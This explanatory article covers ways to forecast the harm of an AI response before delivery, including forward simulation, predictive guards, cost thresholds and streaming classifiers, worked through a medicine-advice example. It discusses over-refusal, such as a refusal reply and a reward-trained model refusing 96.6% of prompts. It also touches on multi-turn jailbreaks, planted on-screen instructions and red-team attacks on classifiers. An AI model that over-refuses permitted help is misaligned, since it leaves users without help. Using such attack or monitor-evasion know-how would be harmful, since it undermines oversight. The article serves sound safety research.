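# Assessing the risk of an AI system's response before it reaches the user, and the use of simulated interactions to do it

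## What it means to assess a response before anyone sees it

Assessing an AI system's response before it reaches the user means estimating what harm the response could do. This is possible in every chatbot and every software agent (a language model that operates programs on someone's behalf), because the model writes a text or a command before the surrounding system displays the text or runs the command. Most of the checks that developers add at this point are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm and block whatever falls into them. A check can also estimate what would happen after the response is delivered. One method is *forward simulation*, in which a model generates possible continuations of the interaction, with a second model playing the user or the software environment, and a judge counts the continuations that end badly.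 Control engineers have tested commands against a model of the machine in this way for decades. Its use on conversations is recent, and how far the forecasts can be trusted remains an open question.

### A question about a medicine

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that they stopped taking a prescribed medicine, that they feel better, and that they wonder whether to stay off it. The model drafts three replies:

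- A agrees. Feeling better is a good sign, and staying off the medicine sounds reasonable.
- B asks which medicine it was and points the user to the doctor who prescribed it.
- C refuses to discuss medication.

A may do the most harm of the three. A content classifier would find nothing wrong with it, because it names no drug, gives no dose and is polite. But some medicines control an illness without curing it, so a patient can feel well for a while after stopping and then relapse. Others are dangerous to stop abruptly. Whether A is harmless depends on what the user does after reading it and on which medicine they stopped, which they have not said.

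This user is already off the medicine, and the refusal in C would leave them off it with no new reason to call the doctor. A system that can only block would choose C, but C is less cautious than it looks. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a car heading for an obstacle at speed, where an AI driver can cause the accident by refusing to steer.

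*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the closest published example to the medicine question, in which a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The reply "Take a bowl" breaks no rule, but a few turns later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. The safer reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl at the outset, which takes only a few extra words. In both cases, an action that violates nothing at the time makes a later failure likely or even unavoidable, a problem safety engineers know well.

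### The sequence and its vocabulary

The assessment begins with *candidate responses*, such as A, B and C, which are answers or actions that the system has produced but not yet shown or carried out. The system then predicts what each would lead to. In a forward simulation of the medicine conversation, a *user simulator*, a model that writes the user's side, replies to A as this user might. The chatbot and the simulator then take turns until a chosen end point. One such run is a *branch*, or rollout, and the forecast's *horizon* is the number of turns or actions ahead that it covers. In one branch from A, the user says thank you and leaves. In another, the user mentions three turns later that the tablets were for epilepsy, which a forecast with a two-turn horizon would miss.

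A judge, usually another model, then grades the harm in each branch, and the system combines the grades into an estimate of the risk of A. Based on that estimate, the system shows A, replaces it with B, has the model rewrite A, or passes the matter to a person. Where possible, someone later records what happened to the user. This step is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can learn whether the forecasts were accurate.

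If the system operates software, a *world model* predicts how an action will change the environment, for instance which programs will stop working after an upgrade.

A *guard* is a separate component that judges candidates and may intervene. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) call a guard *reactive* if it judges only the present state and the proposed action, and *predictive* if it also judges where the action is likely to lead. They observed an agent that, while setting up a Python project, tried to change the version of Python on which the whole machine relied. The change looks like a helpful fix, so a reactive guard would probably let it through, much as a classifier would pass A. But it then breaks package managers and other services, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. A predictive guard need not simulate step by step. Chen and colleagues have a language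 model describe the probable long-term effect in words, because they consider multi-step rollouts unreliable when the interface can change or an attacker can interfere. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) that more prediction does not reliably improve safety.

Two rates describe how well a guard's verdicts match reality. *Risk recall* is the share of truly harmful cases that the guard flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Either number alone can mislead badly. In a simulated driving task, Pandya and colleagues had several language models judge whether the car would remain safe after each proposed move. OpenAI's GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, correctly flagged 92% of the unsafe moves, which sounds excellent until one sees that it also flagged 98% of the safe ones. The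 small guard that the team had trained on simulated outcomes raised false alarms on 1% of safe moves but caught only 56% of unsafe ones, since it overestimated its own ability to steer out of trouble. (The team measured each model against what its own recovery manoeuvres achieved, so this is not a strict contest between the two.)

A guard that outputs probabilities can also be tested for *calibration*, which is how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies. If a guard is calibrated, about one in ten of the replies it gives a 10% chance of harm will do harm. A guard can rank A, B and C in the right order and still be badly calibrated. This matters when a developer writes a rule such as "block anything above 5%", because the developer is relying on a score of 5% to mean a 5% chance of harm.

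Developers can run the sequence during live use or before release. During live use, they assess one reply to one person, who is waiting, so there is time for only a few branches. Before release, they estimate how often the model will give replies like A across all the conversations it will have. This simulation can run for days, and it doesn't have to get each conversation right because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, although a bias shared by all the simulated users does not. Pre-release work can also use real conversations, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) does.

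### Origins in control engineering and robotics

Reachability analysis starts from unwanted states, such as a collision, and works backwards to find the states that could lead to them. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, cite its use in autonomous driving, where the car's controller avoids commands that lead into these states. A car accelerating towards a traffic jam can become unable to avoid a crash well before it hits anything. The *safe set* consists of the states from which a controller can avoid the unwanted states indefinitely.

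Computing the whole safe set becomes very hard as the system grows more complex. A *predictive safety filter* avoids the computation by checking one proposed command at a time. In the simplest version of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter receives a command $u_L$ from a learning algorithm and searches for a plan of $N$ commands that solves

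$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_L - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathbb{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathbb{U},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted state after $i$ steps, $f$ is the model of the machine, $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ contain the permitted states and commands, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a small region where engineers already know how to keep the machine safe. The filter looks for a plan whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one, and which stays within the limits throughout and ends in $\mathcal{S}$. If the proposed command can begin such a plan, the filter passes it through unchanged; otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that can. If no such plan exists, the machine follows the backup plan from an earlier step, which still leads to $\mathcal{S}$.

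This guarantee is stronger than a risk score, and it depends entirely on $f$. The full version allows for an uncertain model and guarantees safety with a chosen probability, but only if the uncertainty is modelled correctly. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail.

The robot that Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe in *Towards an Ethical Robot* comes closer to forward simulation as people now practise it with language models. Its model is a simulator, containing the robot, its surroundings and another moving actor, where a classical controller would typically have a set of equations for the machine alone. Winfield and colleagues call the mechanism a *consequence engine*. It loops through the robot's possible next actions, simulates each one, and rates the danger to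 everyone present from 0 (safe) through 4 (a low-speed collision) to 10 (fatal). Their illustration has a human walking towards a hole in the ground:

| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

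If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous to the human, which here is the collision. Standing still, the robot's equivalent of a refusal, scores 10. The engine runs beside the ordinary controller and inhibits actions it has rated as bad, which is also a guard's job. An article on Robohub stresses that the engine does not drive the robot.

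The team built this with small wheeled robots, one of them standing in for the human, and a virtual hole. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the engine restarted every half second, so each cycle allowed about 300 seconds of simulation. That was enough to test about 30 candidate actions with a horizon of 10 seconds. Doubling the horizon would have halved the number of candidates, and the same tradeoff applies to any forward simulation with a fixed amount of computing time.

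Alone in the arena, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When a second robot stood in for a human and headed for the hole, the first intercepted and deflected it every time. With two stand-ins heading for the hole at once, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. These successes depended a good deal on chance, because the robot tried to reach both when the two dangers appeared at the same moment, and it could reach neither unless small differences in starting position and timing broke the tie. Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule, but they considered the choice a matter of ethics rather than engineering.

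Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then tried to prove that such an engine chooses correctly. They rebuilt the scene on a five-by-five grid and used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. They confirmed that a human in danger never fell into the hole if the robot had a clear path to them. They could not confirm that humans never fell in at all, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Such proofs cover the engine's choice given its simulated outcomes, but not whether the simulation resembles a real arena, which is where conversational forecasts are weakest.

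### When the thing simulated is a person

The robot that stood in for a human in Winfield's experiment was very easy to simulate, because it drove straight ahead and swerved when its sensors detected an obstacle. The consequence engine modelled its path as perfectly straight, which was slightly wrong, but rerunning the simulation every half second corrected the error as the robots drew closer. A chatbot, by contrast, may have no chance to reassess reply A after sending it, since the user can close the window and act on it.

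There are also no known equations for how people behave. In Bajcsy and Fisac's formal treatment, the human's beliefs and intentions, and the rule that turns them into actions, are all unknown to the AI. A language model trained on human writing can stand in for $f$, but the forecast then depends on how that model represents people. An experiment by Pandya and colleagues illustrates how much this can matter. In it, an AI adviser talks to a driver played by a second language model. With an ordinary simulated driver, 84.9% of trips reached the goal safely, compared with 53.3% when the driver was instructed to heed only advice that seemed urgent. The adviser was the same guard in both conditions, and its prompt included the correct manoeuvre. A forecast based only on the first driver would have greatly overestimated the adviser's safety with the second.

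Another difficulty is that a user can type anything, whereas the robot chose among some 30 points on a floor. Control theory handles open possibilities by assuming the worst. Bajcsy and Fisac count a situation as safe only if the AI can avoid failure against *every* human behaviour that the analysis allows. If it allows everything, the medicine question has no safe answer, because a user can stay off the medicine and fall ill after B just as after A. The analyst therefore has to exclude some behaviours, such as people knowingly harming themselves, and that limit is again a guess about people. Sampling branches instead estimates how often harm occurs, but it can miss rare harms. If one continuation in a hundred ends in disaster, twenty independent branches will all miss it about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$).

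Open-ended software shares part of this problem. A web page can change between two steps, or an attacker can plant text in it, and a simulation that started from the old page won't include the change.

Some harm is also hard to detect. Collisions and the distance to a hole can be measured, but Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a demeaning remark on the person who reads it. They therefore separate the states in which a person has come to harm from the states in which the AI infers that they may have. A guard can act only on the inference. Harm can build up over many turns that are each acceptable on their own, which is why Ramnauth and colleagues judge whole interactions. They concede that their framework gives no absolute guarantee, because it has to estimate the state of the conversation and because social norms are hard to turn into criteria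 that a program can check.

For the medicine question, this undermines the last step of the sequence, recording the outcome. A relapse would happen weeks after the conversation, and the log would end with the user's thanks whether or not they relapsed. To check the calibration of the forecast for A, a developer would have to find out some other way what happened to the people who received A.

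## Deciding which harms count and turning them into a number

A developer studying what happened to people who received reply A would first have to decide which harms to look for. A relapse obviously counts. It is less clear whether to count a fortnight of anxiety, a seizure at the wheel that injures somebody else, or a relapse that the user would have had anyway. The developer has to make these choices before forecasting, because a forecast gives the probability of a specified outcome. The choices can also change how a reply is judged even when the probabilities stay the same.

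### Whose harm, and over what period

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the safety of advice depends on who receives it. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and finance questions that anyone might ask. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer on a seven-point safety scale, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile written by someone with professional experience in the field. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). For highly vulnerable users with several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few such problems, they scored 5 to 6, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, slightly strict for them.

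The team did not formally validate the judge against human experts, and they trust the direction of the gap more than its size. The judge might also mark answers down merely because it has just read about the user's misfortunes. Still, the result fits the medicine question, where A is much worse for a user with epilepsy than for most people. In a second study, the team included up to five facts about the user in the question, as users might do themselves, but this did not fully close the gap.

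The developer chooses the period over which harm counts separately from the forecast's horizon. If the developer wants to count a relapse a month later, the judge has to guess from the last simulated turn whether one will happen.

### Turning a policy into rules

Most developers already have a written policy on what their system may do, but it is usually a long document that no program can apply directly. Chen and colleagues convert the policy into rules in three steps. A language model picks out the passages that forbid or require something, then merges those that overlap. The last step adds a general rule against drifting away from the user's goal. Each finished rule has a scope, a description, definitions of its terms and a risk level. *ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a similar format, then translates each rule into formal logic, which a program can verify.

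Take an invented policy: "Do not advise users to change a prescribed medicine; refer them to a clinician. Answer health questions clearly." The method in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) would split this into units with one condition and one action each:

1. If the user asks about changing a prescribed medicine, do not advise a change.
2. If the user asks about changing a prescribed medicine, refer them to a clinician.
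3. If the user asks a health question, answer it clearly.

A language model then sorts pairs of rules into duplicates, overlaps, conflicts and independent rules. To save work, it compares only rules that share a tag, such as "medicine". *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) adds a logic solver that checks for rules that would require and forbid the same thing in the same situation. Its method also rewords the source clause slightly to see whether the extracted rule reverses. An optional step tags each rule according to whether it has an objective pass-or-fail test, which a rule like "Answer clearly" probably lacks.

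B arguably satisfies all three rules. C satisfies only the first. A breaks the second, and it also breaks the first if agreeing with a decision the user has already made counts as advice. The policy doesn't settle that, and a better forecast won't either. Chen and colleagues had the same problem. They attribute one of the main types of failure in their guard to vague policies, which lead the guard to confuse real risks with harmless context.

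An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, but it can still break their rule about the user's goal. In one of their cases, a user asked an agent to indent some lines of code. An attacker had planted instructions to stop on the screen, and the agent gave up. The guard flagged this as a violation, partly because giving up did not advance the task. Under such a rule, refusal C would need a justification too.

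### Expected cost

Rules give verdicts of pass or fail. They can't rank a reply that certainly breaks a minor rule against one that has a small chance of killing someone. For that, the developer needs a severity for each harm. The expected cost of a reply $r$ is then

$$\text{cost}(r)=\sum_i p_i(r)\,s_i + u(r),$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the probability that $r$ leads to harm $i$, $s_i$ is the severity of that harm in points, and $u(r)$ is the cost of giving a worse answer than the user could have had. The probabilities might come from counting simulated branches or from a model's direct estimate.

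Here is the medicine question with invented numbers and one kind of harm, a serious relapse. B adds half a point of friction for the user, who has to answer a question and call a doctor. C adds two points because the user gets no help.

| Reply | Chance of harm | Cost of worse answer | Total if harm = 100 points | Total if harm = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agrees | 3% | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
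| B: asks and refers | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C: refuses | 1% | 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

At 100 points, B scores far higher than A, which is no better than a refusal. At 10 points, A scores highest. The forecast is the same in both columns, so the ranking changes only because of the severity scale. A and B tie at 20 points, where the penalty for A's extra 2.5 percentage points of risk equals the penalty for B's friction. B scores higher than C, the refusal, on any scale because it is both safer and more helpful, so people who disagree about severity can still agree to rule out C.

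Many scoring schemes leave out $u$. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, scores a response as

$$S = H_q \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8},$$

where $H_q$ is the hazard level of the question from 1 to 5, and $E$ and $N$ rate from 1 to 4 how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, so a refusal always scores zero. That is reasonable for questions about dangerous science. Applied to the medicine question, it would make C perfect by definition. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) instead counts lost usefulness, wrongly blocked answers and added delay as costs of their own, next to the harm that still gets through.

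### The blocking threshold

A guard that can only pass or block a reply needs a cutoff. Let $p$ be the chance that the reply does harm, $H$ the cost of a harm let through, and $c$ the cost of a wrongful block. Passing the reply costs $pH$ on average. Blocking it costs $c$ only if the reply was harmless, so $(1-p)c$ on average. Blocking is cheaper when $(1-p)c < pH$, which rearranges to

$$p > p^* = \frac{c}{c+H}.$$

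With $c=2$ and $H=100$, the threshold is about 2%, and the guard blocks A. Lowering $H$ to 10 raises the threshold to about 17%, and A passes. Conversely, a developer who sets a rule to block anything above 5% has implicitly decided that a harm let through is 19 times as bad as a wrongful block.

The derivation assumes that blocking removes the danger, but in the medicine question C still leaves a 1% chance of harm. If a block leaves a risk $q$ and always carries a penalty of $c$, blocking is better only when $p > q + c/H$. Here the threshold is 1% + 2% = 3%, which equals A's risk, so A and C tie in the table at 100 points.

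A threshold also works only if scores mean the same thing across different sets of requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that one guard gave much higher harm scores, on average, to one set of harmful requests than to another. A cutoff that works well on the first set may protect less well on the second.

### Why an average can hide a catastrophe

An expected loss treats a certain loss of 1 point the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which they are accepting, and the larger loss may be irreversible. A small sample of branches will also nearly always miss a harm this rare and estimate its probability as zero. If the severity scale stops at 100 points, the harm adds only 0.01 points to the total even when its probability is estimated correctly.

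Verbal scales can also be ambiguous when a severe harm is very unlikely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades responses on four levels that combine severity with likelihood. A response is "Negligible" if harm is extremely unlikely, and "High" if its worst case is severe. A response with a tiny chance of a terrible outcome fits both descriptions, so the grader has to choose between them.

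### A tree of harms and benefits

The fullest published version of the additive approach is by Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*. Given a prompt, their system supposes that a chatbot answers it helpfully and builds a tree of consequences. It lists the people and groups whom the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. Every effect carries three labels:

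- likelihood, which is Low (under 30%), Medium (30% to 70%) or High (above 70%)
- severity, in four steps from Minor (isolated and reversible) to Major (systemic and irreversible)
- immediacy, which is either immediate or downstream

A separate formula multiplies the weights of each effect's labels and adds up the products, counting benefits as negative. A total above zero means the prompt is unsafe to answer. The formula has only 28 weights, and anyone can inspect or change them. For "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the largest single harm added 0.21, and several benefits, such as better security training in companies, subtracted 0.13 each. The total was −0.05, so the prompt was rated safe by a small margin. A company worried about fraud could raise the weight on financial loss enough to change the rating to unsafe.

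Li and colleagues had large models generate 18.5 million labelled features for about 19,000 prompts, then trained two small models to imitate the large ones. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. Averaged over public benchmarks, the system scored 81.2, compared with 71.7 for the best specialised moderation model and 81.6 for GPT-4 without a tree. Its advantage over GPT-4 is therefore that people can trace and adjust its decisions, rather than greater accuracy. The system took about 6 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.2 for the best specialised model.

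The team chose the weights to reproduce the labels on 500 prompts labeled only as harmful or benign, and low-likelihood effects ended up with weights near zero. The risk of relapse is far below 30% for all three medicine replies, so with these weights it would add almost nothing to any of their scores. Every severity level above Minor received the same weight. When the team shuffled the severity labels at random, F1 on one test set went from 88.8 to 89.1, whereas shuffling the likelihoods cut it to 76.6. The fitted score therefore depends mostly on how probable the harms are and very little on how bad they are. A developer could correct the weights by hand, but measuring agreement with ordinary safety labels would not reveal the need to.

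The scheme depends on a language model to list the important effects, because an effect missing from the tree counts as zero. Given a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants, the system missed the physical harm to the infants. Crowd workers who reviewed its trees found 76.5% of the affected parties plausible, but only 54.4% of the harmful effects.

The deeper objection is to adding harms and benefits together at all, because many small benefits can then outweigh one grave harm to someone else. Li and colleagues accept that such a sum will not be enough for safe decisions, and note that some values have no common unit.

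### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability of one specified harm instead of calculating the sum. They illustrate this with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts can go badly wrong if the right member is in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the highest forecast of harm, the true probability cannot exceed that forecast. Because some theories are far less plausible than others, the method uses only those that the data still support.

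Suppose A's 3% risk is an average over two theories (again with invented numbers). On the first, which has a 90% probability, people who feel well after stopping a medicine are usually fine, and A has a 1% chance of doing harm. On the second, feeling well is very weak evidence of being fine, and the chance of harm is 21%. The weighted average is $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times21\%=3\%$, while the cautious answer is the higher of the two chances, 21%.

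In the general version, a theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every likelier theory. Call the resulting set $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$. For a proposed action $x$ and the true theory $\tau^*$,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau).$$

This holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's weight before any data came in. So the true theory must be among those considered from the start. If it began with a weight of 10% and the developer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. A larger $\alpha$ can be worse than averaging. For example, at $\alpha=0.2$ the second theory about the medicine drops out, and the cautious estimate for A is 1%.

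Bengio and colleagues tried the guard on a toy problem, a gambling machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high. The agent learned which levers paid best over at most 25 pulls, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a small $\alpha$, the guard rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it allowed dangerous pulls and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did roughly as well as a guard that averaged over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guard given the true theory failed to prevent explosions in many games when it allowed a 10% risk per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk lead to an explosion about 93% of the time ($1-0.9^{25}$).

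The experiment shows how much less useful the guarantee can make an agent in a world with only 1,024 possible reward vectors. But nobody can list every theory of how people respond to medical advice. The team names this as an open problem, along with finding the cautious theory quickly and preventing an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this idea into a proposed guard, Scientist AI, which makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own. The guard would be cautious about the meaning of the rules as well as about theories of the world, so it would also raise a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guard weaker than the system it oversees cannot reliably block every harmful prompt,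 and that if the guard is equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted system. The first point means that a weaker guard can't be a perfect filter, but it leaves open how much such a guard would catch in practice.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest version, which compares releasing an output with withholding it. The guard withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set amount. If we treat C as withholding, A raises the log-odds by about 1.1, while B lowers them and passes. The rule assumes that withholding is the conservative option. The paper says a separate analysis is needed when withholding carries its own risk, as it does in C. Many releases that each pass the test could still add up to a large risk, so a developer has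 to check or assume a limit on the total.

A theorem in the 2026 paper also bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to hide a harm. It does not cover ordinary errors caused by missing data, which are the most likely reason a predictor would get the medicine question wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave people to define harm, and add that a definition that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably already solve the problem of aligning AI.

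## Scoring a response or a conversation without simulating anything

The formulas for expected cost and the blocking threshold assume that the probability of harm is already known. Training a model on labelled examples to output a score directly is the way to estimate it with the least computation. Such a model is fast enough to run on every message. A forward simulation needs many more model calls, so it is worth running only if it predicts harm better than these scores do.

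### Classifying a finished answer

An output classifier takes the conversation and the complete answer and returns a label. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open family of such classifiers, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Each one receives a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and outputs a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe), a harm category, and whether the answer was a refusal.

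To create the "controversial" label, the team trained versions of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and applied the label wherever the versions disagreed. An operator decides whether to treat controversial text as safe or unsafe. On one public set of user prompts, the largest classifier's F1 score was 68.9 with controversial text counted as unsafe and 82.8 with it counted as safe. On another set, the scores were 91.4 and 76.0, in the same order. The classifier's outputs were the same under both settings, so part of the apparent error comes from disagreement among the people who wrote the labels. For answers in English, F1 averaged 83.9, compared with 67.5 for Meta's Llama Guard 4, although the 83.9 uses whichever setting scored better on each test set.

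Eight of the categories apply to answers, among them violence, sexual content, personal information and copyright. None covers bad medical advice. The nearest is self-harm, which includes encouraging dangerous activities that could cause serious injury, but reply A would fit only on a generous reading. A developer could add a medical category, which would help with an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, but it wouldn't settle whether reply A is safe while the medicine is unknown.

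Refusal C, on the other hand, passes easily. When the Qwen Team trained a small chat model with the classifier's verdict as its only reward, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of mostly harmful prompts. With a reward that also counted helpfulness, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and a separate classifier still rated 98.1% of the answers safe.

### Classifying an answer as the model writes it

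Chatbots usually display text while they are still writing it. A classifier that scores only finished answers must either delay the answer or judge text that the user has already read. A *streaming classifier* produces a new score as each token (a word or part of one) arrives, so the system can stop the answer partway through. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares such classifiers and counts an answer as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. Under that rule, one stray high score is enough to block a harmless answer, and longer answers have more chances of being blocked this way.

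In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage streaming system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes internally as it generates text, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, the team estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

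If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The system also averages the probe's score over neighbouring tokens to keep single tokens from triggering the probe.

The probe is designed to react to harm in an answer rather than forecast it. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Because the labels cover whole answers, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, which is a correct forecast if half of the answers that begin this way end badly. The team changed the training to concentrate on the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, which lets the opening keep a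 low score. This is sensible for a filter, since the opening does no damage.

The team ran the system silently on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The probe's frequent false alarms are acceptable because they only trigger a second check. Some of the system's flags were presumably correct, so less than 0.05% of traffic was flagged by mistake.

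Harmful exchanges that the system misses are harder to measure. Hired attackers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence about determined attackers in one narrow field, but it doesn't show what share of harmful exchanges the system missed in ordinary use.

The added cost has fallen a great deal. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing cost of the guarded model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system needs 3.5% of the computing that the team's last-generation classifiers needed. (That percentage is relative to the older classifiers rather than to the guarded model, so it is not comparable with the 23.7%.)

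### Forecasting from the conversation so far

A person can also split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained a model called RECAST to predict where such a conversation is heading. After each turn, meaning one user message and the chatbot's reply, it estimates how many turns remain until the chatbot's first unsafe response. It uses only the text, and it works in six steps:

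1. A text encoder converts each turn into 1,024 numbers, and RECAST adds information about the turn's position.
2. One part of the network compares neighbouring turns within a short window, to capture the direction in which the conversation is moving.
3. Another part condenses the whole history into a fixed number of memory slots, so that an early remark can still count much later.
4. The current turn determines how much weight each piece of recent and distant history receives. RECAST combines the two kinds of evidence, and the product of the two, into a *risk state*.
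5. It computes how the evidence has changed since the previous turn.
6. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes the sequence of states and changes and outputs a probability for each possible waiting time.

With a horizon of three turns there are four possibilities: the first unsafe response comes in one, two or three turns, or it doesn't come within three. If $\pi_t(h)$ is the probability, after turn $t$, of a wait of $h$ turns, the alarm score is

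$$R_t = \pi_t(1)+\pi_t(2)+\pi_t(3) = 1-\pi_t(>3).$$

In one conversation about car security, the user had asked about several anti-theft technologies by turn four, but RECAST still gave a 90% probability that no unsafe response would come within three turns. At turn five, the user asked whether gaps between those protections left some cars exposed. RECAST then gave a 41% probability that an unsafe response would come in two turns and 42% that it would come in three. The alarm score rose to 85%, above the 50% threshold, and the unsafe response came two turns later. When the team deleted turn three from the history, the score at turn five fell to 0.4%, so the alarm depended on how the question connected with earlier ones.

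Lin and colleagues built a set of 10,000 conversations covering seven kinds of risk, half of them harmful. They took multi-turn attacks from published collections, then used language models to lengthen them and to write harmless conversations on the same subjects. RECAST raised an alarm before 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. It took 48 milliseconds per turn, about 1.4% of the time the chatbots needed to reply. An ordinary transformer of the same size caught 87.4% with a false alarm rate of 17.9%, so RECAST's more elaborate design mainly reduces false alarms.

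The 88.3% is generous because any alarm before the failure counts, however early. When the team lowered the threshold to 30%, the average lead grew to 3.32 turns. That is longer than the three-turn horizon, so some of the alarms counted as successful must have sounded when no failure was due within it.

The harmless counterparts may also make the task easier than it looks. In the car example, the chatbot in the harmless version refused to explain how thieves exploit the weaknesses. If such refusals are common in the harmless half, a model can partly separate the two halves by detecting them, which is little help in predicting how a conversation without a refusal will develop.

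A live test gave much weaker results. The team ran four automated attack methods against three chatbots and ended each conversation at the first alarm. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71.5% to 45.9%, so RECAST stopped about 36% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far fewer than 88%. The reduction was 41% for attack methods in the training data and 32% for new ones, so unfamiliar attacks explain only a small part of the gap. A safeguard that judges the conversation history without forecasting did about as well, with a success rate of 45.7%. Adding the largest Qwen3Guard classifier to RECAST lowered the success rate to 40.4%, so the two catch partly different attacks.

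### How often an alarm would be right

In the data set, every second conversation is harmful. In ordinary use nearly all conversations are harmless, and this changes what an alarm means. Lin and colleagues count a false alarm whenever a harmless conversation triggers a warning at any turn. The 12.3% therefore applies to whole conversations, and the calculation needs the share of whole conversations that turn harmful. Call that share $b$, the risk recall $r$ and the false alarm rate $f$. The share of alarms that are right is

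$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

For 100,000 conversations, with $r=88.3\%$ and $f=12.3\%$:

| Conversations that turn harmful | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44,150 | 6,150 | 88% |
| 1% | 883 | 12,177 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 12,288 | 0.7% |

A stricter threshold hardly helps. At 70%, the strictest threshold the team tested, recall is 85.7% and the false alarm rate is 9.8%, so if 1% of conversations turn harmful, about 8% of alarms are correct. For half of alarms to be correct with the original threshold's recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, a fourteenth of the rate at that threshold.

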